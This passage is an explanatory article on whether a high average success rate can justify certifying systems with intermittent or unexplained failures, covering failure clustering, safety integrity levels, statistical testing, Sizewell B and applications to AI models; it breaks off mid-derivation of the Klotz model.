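# Intermittent and unexplained failures: can a high average success rate be certified?

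## Background: success rates, dependability and the arrangement of failures

A success rate is the share of occasions on which a system does what its users need. Engineers, regulators and buyers use success rates to decide whether to rely on a system, such as a relay that shuts down a boiler or an AI model that answers customers' questions. The rate measures how often a system fails but not how the failures are arranged, for example whether they occur on the same inputs, in the same hours or for the same users. Some systems also fail for reasons nobody has found. Reliability engineers have long asked whether a high success rate can justify certifying such a system, and the same question now arises for many AI models.

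Suppose two programs read the totals off scanned invoices, and each gets 99% right. The predictable program misreads every handwritten invoice, which make up 1% of the pile, and reads every printed one correctly. The unpredictable program has a 1% chance of misreading any invoice, printed or handwritten, and this chance is independent each time it reads the same page. Over 10,000 invoices, each program makes about 100 mistakes, but it is not obvious that they deserve the same certificate.

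Sending the handwritten invoices to a clerk removes all of the predictable program's mistakes but only about one of the unpredictable program's hundred. Reading every invoice twice does not help the predictable program, which is wrong both times. The unpredictable program is wrong both times on only about one invoice in 10,000, and its two readings disagree on about 200 more, which somebody can check. If new customers raise the share of handwritten invoices to a fifth, the predictable program's success rate drops to 80%, while the unpredictable program's stays at 99%.

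*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model carries out tasks through actions such as running code or placing orders. The paper points out that an agent's accuracy can be the same whether its failures all fall on tasks that people can recognise beforehand or occur without warning, but people can divide the work between themselves and the agent only if the failures are recognisable. This favours the predictable program. The double reading and the new customers favour the other program, so which one deserves the better rating, if either does, depends on what the office knows about its invoices and how it can use that knowledge.

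### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from a committee effort that began in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, brought that work together in 2004. A *failure* occurs when a system does not deliver the service its users require. A *fault* is the defect or condition that causes a failure. An *error* is the intermediate step, a wrong internal state that may or may not reach the outside. For example, a bad line of code can lie dormant for years until some input activates it and a variable takes a wrong value. If that value reaches the user, the system has failed, but many errors are overwritten or corrected by a later step first.

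On this account, whether a system has failed depends on what it is for, not just on its written specification. A program can follow its specification exactly and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that some failures are therefore open to dispute and take judgement to identify.

*Dependability* is the degree to which reliance on a system's service is justified. It covers availability (readiness to give correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences) and a few related properties. Under the taxonomy's working test, a dependable system avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". The test doesn't depend on how the failures are arranged, so two systems whose failures are equally frequent and equally severe get the same result.

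A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to act: a page to read, an overheating boiler to shut down. The *probability of failure on demand*, or *pfd*, is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand, which is one minus the average success rate. "Randomly chosen" needs a population to choose from, and the *operational profile* supplies it: the probabilities with which different kinds of demand occur in real use. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that a demand is of kind *x*, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the system fails on a demand of that kind, then

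pfd = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*),

with the sum running over all kinds of demand. For the predictable program *f* is 1 on handwritten invoices and 0 on printed ones. For the unpredictable program it is 0.01 on everything. The pfd is a single weighted mean of *f*, and very different functions have the same mean. It also belongs to the profile as much as to the program, which is why new customers could take the predictable program from 99% to 80% without anyone changing a line of its code.

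*Certification* is an independent body's statement that a product, process or system meets a scheme's requirements. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A success rate from testing may be part of that evidence, but the argument has to connect it to the stated use.

### What 99% is worth on an industrial scale

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. It defines four grades of required dependability, called *safety integrity levels* (SILs), and the measure used for each grade depends on how often the system has to act. According to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), a safety function in low demand mode acts only on demand and no more than once a year, while one in high demand mode acts on demand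 more often than that. In continuous mode, the function is always at work. The standard uses the average pfd for low demand mode and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for the other two.

| Level | Average pfd (low demand) | Success rate this implies | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 90% to 99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 99% to 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
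| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Each band includes its lower failure probability and excludes its upper one, so a system that fails on exactly one demand in a hundred belongs to SIL 1, the lowest grade the standard defines. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* describes functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less as "sub-SIL".

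A 99% success rate is roughly what Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) will credit to an attentive person in very good conditions. HSE assumes that an operator in a well designed plant fails to take the correct action on about one demand in ten. Where the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it allows a claim of no better than one failure in a hundred demands.

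A 1% failure rate is much worse for a system in constant use. A program that handled 100 demands an hour, failed on 1% of them and did something dangerous each time it failed would produce one dangerous failure an hour. SIL 1 in high demand mode requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours. This comparison overstates the problem for AI models, because the SIL bands count only dangerous failures and most AI failures endanger nobody. Meeting the required failure rate is also not enough to achieve a SIL, because IEC 61508 sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and maintain a system.

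The average pfd in the table can cover a pfd that changes over time. A shutdown valve can stick without anyone noticing, because it stays still until there is a demand. HSE explains that the probability that such a hidden failure has already happened, and with it the pfd, rises until somebody reveals and repairs the failure. Suppose engineers test a valve once a year, and the probability that it has stuck rises evenly from zero just after one test to 2% just before the next. Its average pfd is 1%, which gives it the same success rate as the two invoice programs, but its failures are arranged differently from those of either program. The risk is highest towards the end of the year, and once the valve has stuck it fails on every demand until it is repaired.

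### Failures over inputs, runs, time and copies

*Failure structure* means the arrangement of failures, as distinct from their number. It has at least four dimensions, and failures can be *clustered* in each, meaning that they occur together more often than they would by chance.

Failures that cluster over inputs form a *failure region*, a set of neighbouring or similar inputs that all make the system fail. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, distinguish a region's failure rate (its size as a share of all possible inputs) from its failure pattern (its shape and spread). Their failure rate counts every possible input equally, whereas the pfd weights inputs by how often they occur in use. A region that holds 1% of the inputs can therefore account for no failures in service or for a great many.

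The testing literature sorts failure patterns into block, strip and point. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of each in a few lines of faulty code that work on two whole numbers, X and Y.

- **Block.** The program should return twice X whenever both numbers lie between 1 and 9, and returns X instead. It fails on all 81 pairs in that square and on nothing outside it.
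- **Strip.** The program should change formulas between Y = 1 and Y = 2, but the programmer put the boundary one step too low. Every pair with Y = 1 comes out wrong whatever X is, which on a plot is a thin line right across the plane.
- **Point.** The program subtracts where it should add, but only when X and Y are both multiples of four. The failures are isolated dots with correct answers all around them. (Where Y is zero the mistake is harmless.)

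Huang and colleagues report that the researchers who proposed this classification considered blocks and strips more common than points. Chen and colleagues list several independent studies in which the inputs that caused failure tended to form connected regions. The programs studied ranged from simulated missile control to a large collection written by many programmers.

One of these studies, *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (Bishop, 1993), suggests why. It examined two Fortran programs that decide when to shut down a nuclear reactor, written separately to a specification from the UK Atomic Energy Authority. For each fault, Bishop plotted fifteen two-dimensional slices of the input space around a known failure point. All 30 faults occupied connected regions, many angular and elongated. Typical mistakes in such a program are a misplaced boundary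 between two calculations, a wrong table entry or too little numerical precision, and each makes a whole range of values wrong. If the calculations before and after the mistake are smooth, that range corresponds to a connected patch of inputs. Later steps may shrink the patch by correcting some of the wrong values. Where the earlier calculations are not smooth, a single fault can produce several separate patches, so failures that look unrelated may have one cause.

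Bishop conceded that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones developers had already caught, unlike the faults that survive into service. The results are also harder to extend to language models, because "neighbouring" has a plain meaning for numbers but not for requests in English. Two sentences that differ by one word may be close or far apart, depending on what the system does with them. Language models may well have failure regions, but someone has to propose a measure of similarity before anyone can map them.

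If the same handwritten invoice is run a hundred times, the predictable program fails every time and the unpredictable program fails about once. A system can also fail every time but in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues cite a New York City chatbot for businesses that in 2024 gave ten journalists different answers to the same question. All the answers were incorrect, so the chatbot was perfectly consistent when scored only as success or failure.

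Failures can cluster in time. In August and September 2025, several faults degraded the answers of Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. From August 5, it affected about 0.8% of requests. The share rose after a routine change to traffic distribution on August 29, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. That hour would have barely changed a success rate averaged over the whole summer.

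The remaining dimension is how failures are distributed across copies and users. If a thousand ticket machines run a program whose author assumed that February always has 28 days, they all fail on February 29. That is one day in 1,461, so if demand is steady the pfd is about 0.0007, which is in the SIL 3 band. If the machines broke down separately at the same rate, less than one would be out of order on any day, on average, whereas the February fault leaves the operator with no working machines for one day every four years. Engineers call failures in which similar errors bring down several components together *common-mode failures*, and they are the usual worry about installing identical backups.

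Failures can also be spread unevenly among users who share the same system. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a wrongly configured server had handled a request, the follow-up requests probably went to the same server. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, and some of them were affected much more than the overall percentage suggests.

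### How the dimensions come apart

Failures can be clustered in one dimension without being clustered in another. Suppose a language model gets long multiplications wrong on three attempts in ten and everything else right. If one demand in thirty is a long multiplication, the model succeeds on 99% of demands, like the invoice programs. Its failures are clustered in inputs, since they all occur on long multiplications, but no one can tell which attempt at a given multiplication will fail. The misrouted Claude requests were clustered in time and across users, but the immediate cause was the server that received a request, not the question in it. The ticket machines' failures are clustered in inputs (one date), in time (one day) and across copies (all of them), and repeated runs on the bad date all give the same result.

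The dimensions are not fully separate either, because the order in which demands arrive can turn one kind of clustering into another. Suppose an aircraft's control software has a failure region covering 1% of its inputs. If the inputs varied randomly from cycle to cycle, the software would fail on scattered single cycles, with an average of 99 successes between failures. But real inputs such as speed and altitude change gradually, so once the aircraft enters the region it stays there for a while, and the failures come in bursts. If a burst lasts 50 cycles on average, the mean run of successes between bursts must be 4,950 cycles for the overall failure rate to remain 1%.

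Bishop's account puts this in a formula. Let *t*F be the mean length of a stretch of failures and *t*S the mean length of a stretch of successes. The mean failure rate is

λ = *t*F / (*t*S + *t*F).

Halving the step between inputs doubles both times and leaves λ unchanged, as long as each step is small compared with the width of the region. Experiments on the two reactor programs had already shown the effect. When inputs were drawn independently at random, the lengths of the successful stretches fitted a constant chance of failure. When inputs wandered in small random steps, λ was very similar, but the probability of a successful stretch of exactly *n* cycles fell off as a power of *n*, with an exponent between 1.2 and 1.8 depending on the fault. This is much slower than the exponential decline that a constant chance of failure gives. The classical theory of coin tossing predicts an exponent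 of 1.5, with the running total of heads minus tails representing the distance from the region.

In a simulation in the same paper, Bishop used a failure region covering a tenth of the input space and let the input wander by at most 3% of its range per cycle. Independent random inputs would have given nine successes, on average, before the next failure. The wandering input gave more than 100, counted from the first success after a failure. Once the program had survived 100 cycles, it could expect more than 1,000 further ones, and the figure eventually levelled off above 5,000, because survival was evidence that the input had moved away from the region. If the input instead sweeps steadily through its range, a long run of successes means that the next encounter with the region is nearer. An unbroken run of successes in testing is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the input moves.

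Restarting the program during a burst of failures helps little if the external conditions have not changed. Fast-changing inputs shorten the failure-free periods between bursts, so failures tend to occur when conditions are changing quickly, as in Bishop's example of an aborted landing compared with level flight.

Bursts can also occur without a region. Even with independent random inputs, about half of the faults in the reactor programs produced runs of failure that did not fit a constant probability. These faults corrupted variables that the program carried from one cycle to the next, so an early failure made later ones more likely regardless of the next input.

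### Intermittent, random, scattered, unexplained

People often use *intermittent*, *random*, *scattered* and *unexplained* interchangeably, and many arguments about unreliable systems go wrong as a result. An *intermittent* failure comes and goes under conditions that appear the same. A *random* failure is the outcome of a chance process. The technical report ISO/TR 12489, reproduced in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon under *Random Failure*, defines it as a failure that nobody can predict with certainty, though its rate or probability may be predictable. A *systematic* failure, by contrast, occurs with probability 1 whenever certain conditions hold. *Scattered* failures share no known feature by which anyone could predict them. An *unexplained* failure is one whose cause nobody has found, whatever its statistical pattern.

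The first three words describe a system's behaviour, whereas "unexplained" describes what the people who look after it know, so it can stop applying even though the system hasn't changed. "Scattered" also depends slightly on knowledge, through the words "no known feature". In the point pattern of Chen and colleagues, the failures look unrelated to a tester who has a plot of them but no access to the code, yet they are perfectly predictable to someone who has noticed the multiples of four. A claim that failures are scattered is therefore more useful when it lists the features that somebody has tried.

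A loose connector is the textbook case of an intermittent failure. Vibration and temperature open and close the contact in ways that nobody can forecast in detail, so the failures can also fairly be called "random", and an engineer can estimate their rate. They are scattered over inputs, because the connector drops one message as readily as another, but on a vehicle they may cluster in time, on rough roads. They are unexplained until someone finds the loose pin, which a mechanic may miss because the contact may hold on a workbench. Finding the pin explains the failures, but they remain just as intermittent until someone fixes it.

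Software timing faults are harder to classify. Suppose that two parts of a program write to the same record, and the result is wrong whenever a particular one finishes first. That order always produces the failure, so the failure is systematic in the ISO sense. But the order varies with the load on the machine, so a user who presses the same button twice may see the failure only once. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault *solid* when people can reproduce its activation and *elusive* when they cannot do so systematically. They judge that most faults remaining in large and complex software are elusive, because the conditions that trigger them are rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Their taxonomy classes both elusive software faults and passing physical disturbances as intermittent faults, because they look alike from outside. An intermittent failure therefore need not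 be random, since conditions that appear the same may differ in something the observer did not record.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy. HSE's guidance recommends redundancy and fault detection for random failures, and diversity and a properly managed development process for systematic ones. Elusive faults don't fit neatly into either category. Avižienis and colleagues report that returning to an earlier state and running the same program again has proven adequate against them, much as a second reading helps with the unpredictable invoice program. This tactic fails against a solid fault, so the designers need a separately written program.

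A wrong formula for one date, as in the ticket machines, is none of the first three things. It fails on every run for that date, chance plays no part, and the date predicts every failure. But it may appear in the maintenance log as an outage that began at midnight, affected everything and cleared up by itself a day later, with four years until the next. An engineer who did not think of the calendar could easily file that as an intermittent failure, cause unknown, and would be right only about the cause being unknown.

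A language model that samples its output computes a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and draws one from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce a right answer and then a wrong one. These failures are intermittent and, in the strict sense, random, but they can still cluster on one kind of task, such as long multiplication. Sampling explains why one run differs from the next, but often nobody can explain why the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 1% rather than one in a million.

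Built-in randomness also makes it easy to mistake a fault for ordinary variation, which is close to what happened with Claude. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to tell apart from the normal range of user feedback, and said the trouble "looked like random, inconsistent degradation". It came from three separate faults. In one of them, an error in a compiler (the software that translates a program into machine instructions) sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. This depended on which operations ran before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the compiler error in one version of Claude, Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in Sonnet 4. After a long investigation the company could not reproduce the error in Sonnet 4, but it withdrew the change there anyway.

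## What testing proves when failures are independent

Someone who wants to buy one of the invoice programs cannot observe its pfd and has to infer it from tests. Suppose the buyer draws *n* invoices at random from the operational profile, runs the program once on each and finds no mistakes. If the pfd were *p*, each test would succeed with probability 1 − *p*. The tests are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others, so the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a pfd above *p* it would be smaller still. A clean run that a bad program would rarely produce is evidence that this program is not bad, and statisticians express the strength of that evidence as

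confidence that pfd ≤ *p* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a claim of 99% success, *p* is 0.01, and 299 tests without a failure give 95% confidence because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. When *p* is small, 95% confidence requires about 3/*p* tests and 99% confidence about 4.6/*p*.

| Pfd at most | Success rate at least | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 29 | 44 |
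| 0.01 | 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The four pfds are the upper limits of SIL 1 to SIL 4. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but each further nine in the success rate takes ten times as many.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the failures are arranged or whether anyone can explain them. Both invoice programs fail on a randomly drawn invoice with probability 0.01, so each has about a 5% chance of processing 299 invoices without a mistake, and a clean run supports the same claim about either program. This holds only if every test is a fresh random draw. A buyer who tested each program on the same hundred pages three times would have 300 results for each, but for the predictable program the 200 repeats would add no information.

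### When some tests fail

A rule that allows no failures rejects many good systems. A program with a pfd of 0.001, ten times better than the 99% claim requires, still has a 26% chance of at least one mistake in 299 tests. The tester can allow for a few failures by running more tests. After *r* failures in *n* tests, the confidence that the pfd is at most *p* is one minus the chance that a system with a pfd of exactly *p* would have failed *r* times or fewer:

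1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with *j* running from 0 to *r*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* tests fail.

| Failures seen | Total tests for pfd ≤ 0.01 at 95% confidence | Total tests for pfd ≤ 0.001 at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 473 | 6,636 |
| 2 | 628 | 8,403 |
| 3 | 773 | 10,042 |

The last column follows Strigini and Littlewood's *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency. Their table uses a slightly different method and gives one fewer test in each row. If the buyer plans 473 tests and tolerates one failure, the program with a pfd of 0.001 passes 92% of the time.

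In every row, the failure rate in the test has to be well below the claimed rate. Three failures in 773 tests is 0.4%. A program that made 100 mistakes on 10,000 invoices would have an observed success rate of 99%, but the confidence that its true rate is at least 99% would be only about 47%. For 95% confidence, it could make no more than about 83 mistakes.

The buyer also has to fix the test plan before testing starts. Suppose the buyer intends to stop at 299 tests if all succeed, but to continue to 473 if there has been one failure. A program with a pfd of 0.01 then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

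The table applies only if nobody alters the system after a failure. Strigini and Littlewood explain that assessors in some safety-critical fields, including nuclear power, treat any changed program as a new one and restart the evaluation. A repair may introduce a new fault, and the harm that fault could do has no upper limit. When a failure is unexplained, the tester has nothing to repair and can only count it and continue. Nobody can then still believe that the system is free of faults, and the count does not reflect that loss.

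### What the confidence refers to

"95% confidence" means that a program with a pfd of 0.01 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a program that passes has a 95% chance of a pfd below 1%, because that chance also depends on how many of the programs were good to begin with. Suppose a firm runs 299 tests on each of 1,000 programs, of which 900 have a pfd of 0.012 and 100 have a pfd of 0.001. About 24 of the worse group and 74 of the better group will pass without a failure. So about a quarter of the programs that pass are outside the 1% limit, although all of them carry the same 95% confidence.

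The Bayesian method does give a probability for the pfd itself, but it requires the assessor to state a belief before the test. This belief is a prior distribution, which assigns a weight to each possible pfd. The assessor then multiplies each weight by the chance that a system with that pfd would have produced the test results. With a flat prior, which puts equal weight on every pfd from 0 to 1, the probability that the pfd is at most *p* after *n* clean tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the classical formula with one extra test. But a flat prior is a strange belief about a serious product, since it gives a 50% chance that the product fails more often than it works.

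Strigini and Littlewood recommend a wider family of priors, the beta distributions, partly because they are easy to update. A beta distribution has two parameters. Each failure adds one to the first, and each success adds one to the second, so prior belief works like tests already run. If an assessor's experience of similar products is equivalent to 2,000 clean tests, only 994 more are needed to reach 95% probability of a pfd below 0.001, compared with 2,994 under a flat prior. Most of the argument is then about whether the experience is equivalent to that many tests.

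People who rely on a system usually want to know how long it will go without failing, and the Bayesian method can answer that too. With a flat prior, the chance that the next *m* demands all succeed after *n* clean tests is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

After 299 clean tests, enough for 95% confidence in a 99% success rate, the chance of another 299 successes is 300/599, or just over a half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the equivalent result for running time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that after *t* hours without failure, an observer with no strong prior belief should put the probability of another *t* hours without failure at one half.

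They conceded that their "ignorance" prior was unrealistic, and an assessor with a better one will get a different answer. So they calculated how good the prior would have to be. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the requirement is a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In the examples they tried, the observer had to believe before the test that this chance was already between 46% and 50%, so the test added almost nothing.

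### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini defend this figure because it amounts to about a one in ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is no worse than this, one copy would have to run without failure for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would take about 34 years.

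The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used calculations like these in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) to argue that every statistical method of establishing such a rate requires more testing than anyone can carry out. Their earlier version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), also considered the risk of rejecting a good system. Its example was a test to distinguish a system that fails once in ten billion hours from one that fails once in a billion, with a 5% risk of rejecting the better system and a 1% risk of accepting the worse. The test has to continue until three failures have occurred, which takes 342 years on average for the better system, even with 10,000 copies running.

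An obvious reply is to run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli worked out when this helps. If a system receives *K* inputs an hour, each test takes *R* hours, and the system may fail with probability *P* during a mission of *t* hours, the expected time to the first failure on test is about

*R* · *K* · *t* / *P*.

Flight control software takes about ten inputs a second. With *P* at one in a billion for a ten-hour flight and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.14 million years. For a system that received one input a day and could still be tested in a tenth of a second, it would take only 1.3 years. Whether testing is practical therefore depends on the kind of system. Butler and Finelli regarded systems of the second kind as rare, because designers of real-time systems tend to use all the computing power they have.

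Sufficient testing is more practical for many AI models. By the same arithmetic, a claim of 99.9% success on independent requests needs only a few thousand tests. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, so running the tests is seldom the hard part.

### Where other evidence runs out

Developers can use the history of their repairs as well as a final clean run. Statisticians have built *reliability growth models* that extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds, and the total testing time was 22 times that. After 130 failures, the estimated mean had risen to 1,054 seconds, but the total testing time was 70 times the new mean. Testing finds the common faults early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and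 fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults caused trouble only once in 5,000 years of execution.

Butler and Finelli extended such a trend to the aviation target, using a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% over six successive versions. If the improvement had continued at the same pace, its developers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

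A development method's good track record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable product in *n* cases out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will be ultra-reliable at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still a one in twelve chance that it won't be. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

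Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two or more would fail together on only about three in a trillion. But in an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one team's program fails on an input, another's is more likely to fail on it too. Voting improved reliability in such experiments, but nobody could say by how much it would do so in a new case without testing the combined system, which brings back the original problem.

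Mathematical proof avoids sampling, but a proof can contain mistakes, and it only establishes that a program matches a formal description, which may be wrong about the world. Littlewood and Strigini expected a combination of all these kinds of evidence to support somewhat stronger claims than any one of them, though far short of one in a billion.

Nearly two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by this conclusion but corrected a common misreading. Others had credited them with a fixed limit, often a pfd of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they said the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Faster computers had made very large simulated tests possible, and the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the means of judging its results could be trusted. They also wanted engineers to state both a claim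 and their confidence in it, and to include doubts about the evidence in that confidence. This seems right, and it applies to the formula at the start of this section, whose 95% covers only chance in the sampling of tests.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two different systems for shutting down the reactor. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes a primary system based on 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler, hardwired secondary one. The original target for the primary system was a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000.

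The licensing evidence for the station's software included intensive testing and a very large analysis of the code, though parts of the code proved too complex to analyse. The test cases did not represent the demands of a real reactor, so nobody could apply the zero-failure formula to them. Littlewood reports that the experts agreed on a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and no better. A second look at the safety case for the whole plant showed that this was enough.

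At 99% confidence, a pfd of 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and the original target requires about 46,000. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test on the larger scale. They needed a simulator because, at one real demand a year, 46,000 demands would take 46,000 years. According to Strigini and Littlewood, the test equipment and its simulator were expensive, but managing the tests statistically added little to the cost.

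Littlewood and Strigini recalled in 2011 that the two systems together were required to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the primary system, the secondary system could fail on no more than 1 in 10,000, provided the two fail independently. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues state in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)…* that engineers cannot assume this independence. In the worst case, the primary system fails on every demand that defeats the secondary, and the pair's failure rate is no better than 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the required limit. Testing the combined figure directly would take about 46 million demands without a failure.

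The same concern arises inside each system. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, describe four redundant channels in each, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. If each channel failed independently on one demand in a hundred, three or more would fail together, enough to prevent a shutdown, on only about four demands in a million. Random breakdowns were therefore a small part of the risk. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, found that common-mode failures limited the reliability they could claim for either system.

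Littlewood proposed a way around part of the difficulty, based on the secondary system being simple enough that it may contain no design faults. If the chance that it has any is *q*, and this is independent of whether the primary system fails on a given demand, then the chance that design faults defeat both systems is at most the primary pfd times *q*. With a primary pfd of 1 in 1,000, *q* would have to be 1 in 10,000 to reach the overall target. That requires great confidence that the secondary system has no design faults, but this kind of independence is easier to believe than independence between the two systems' failures.

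### Four assumptions

The zero-failure formula rests on four assumptions: the tests are independent, they come from the true operational profile, the judge notices every failure, and the system in service is the one that was tested.

Tests are not independent when one leaves something behind that affects the next, or when successive inputs resemble each other. Correlated tests make the estimate too optimistic. Random sampling of a language model's output does not by itself break independence, because each answer involves a new draw.

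*The profile* is hard to get exactly right. Strigini and Littlewood note that an error in it can in theory make the estimate wrong by any amount, and that small errors that hardly affect a claim of 1 in 1,000 can invalidate a claim of 1 in a million.

*The judge* may be a person, a second program or a set of known answers. If it catches each failure with probability *c*, the confidence falls to 1 − (1 − *cp*)ⁿ. A judge that misses one failure in ten raises the requirement for 99% success only from 299 clean tests to 332. This correction works when the misses are scattered across different kinds of failure, but a judge that never recognises a certain kind of mistake will pass it every time, however many tests are run. This could easily happen when one AI model marks the answers of another with similar training.

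An AI product updated every few months breaks the assumption of *the unchanged system*. Under the nuclear rule, every release needs its own run without failures. To claim 99.99% success at 99% confidence with a new release every 90 days, developers would have to judge more than 500 answers a day and find all of them correct, and the run would finish just as the release went out of use. A claim of 99.9% is easier, at about 51 answers a day, and developers can do the testing before release. They need new test cases each time, though, because cases they used to tune the new version are no longer random draws. Updates often change the profile as well, because users who get new features also change how they use the old ones.

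When most of a system is unchanged, its earlier record can count as part of a Bayesian prior for the new version. How much weight the record deserves depends on how similar the two versions are in the ways that affect failure. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody can measure this similarity, and their complaint applies at least as well to a retrained model as to a revised program. Failures can also increase without any change to the model, as when a routine adjustment to server traffic made the misrouting of Claude requests much worse.

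## What testing proves when failures come in clusters

The zero-failure formula assumes that the tests are independent. When failures cluster in time, each success makes another success more likely, so an unreliable system is much more likely to produce a long run without failures than the formula implies. An assessor who has seen no failures also cannot measure how clustered they are.

### Why one failure follows another

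Bishop's reactor programs showed two causes of clustered failures: inputs that stay in a failure region, and a first failure that corrupts the program's internal state. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add that the environment may become harsher. For example, an aircraft may fly into worsening weather, or a driverless car may meet a sudden change in road conditions and make a series of mistakes.

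Language models can show something like corrupted state, because the conversation so far is part of the input to each new answer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model had updated its own previous total correctly, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of its answers were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100.

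Larger models did better with a long, correct history, but even the largest ones tested made more mistakes when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not make more mistakes, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Deleting the history also helped the models that answered directly. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model could keep a simple counter, adding one each time, where it had failed to keep a running total that needed a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.

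A tester can often avoid the problem by choosing the right unit to count as one test. Drawing each input separately and resetting the system between tests removes most of the links between outcomes. Where a reset would make the test unrealistic, the tester can count a whole flight or a whole conversation as one test. A thousand separate conversations of 100 turns are then 1,000 tests, not 100,000. Road trials of driverless cars are harder to divide because successive miles share weather and traffic.

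### The Klotz model

To see how much clustering weakens a clean record, Salako and Zhao use a model that Klotz published in 1973. Its two parameters are *x*, the overall probability of failure (the pfd, for a system that acts on demand), and λ, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. (Bishop's formula used λ for the failure rate itself.) If λ equals *x*, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures come in bursts, and if it is smaller, failures and successes tend to alternate.

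The chance of a failure after a success has to keep the overall rate at *x*. Over a long sequence, the system must enter bursts of failure as often as it leaves them, which makes this chance (1 − λ)*x* / (1 − *x*). For *n* successes in a row, the first test has to succeed and then *n* − 1 successes have to follow a success, so the probability is

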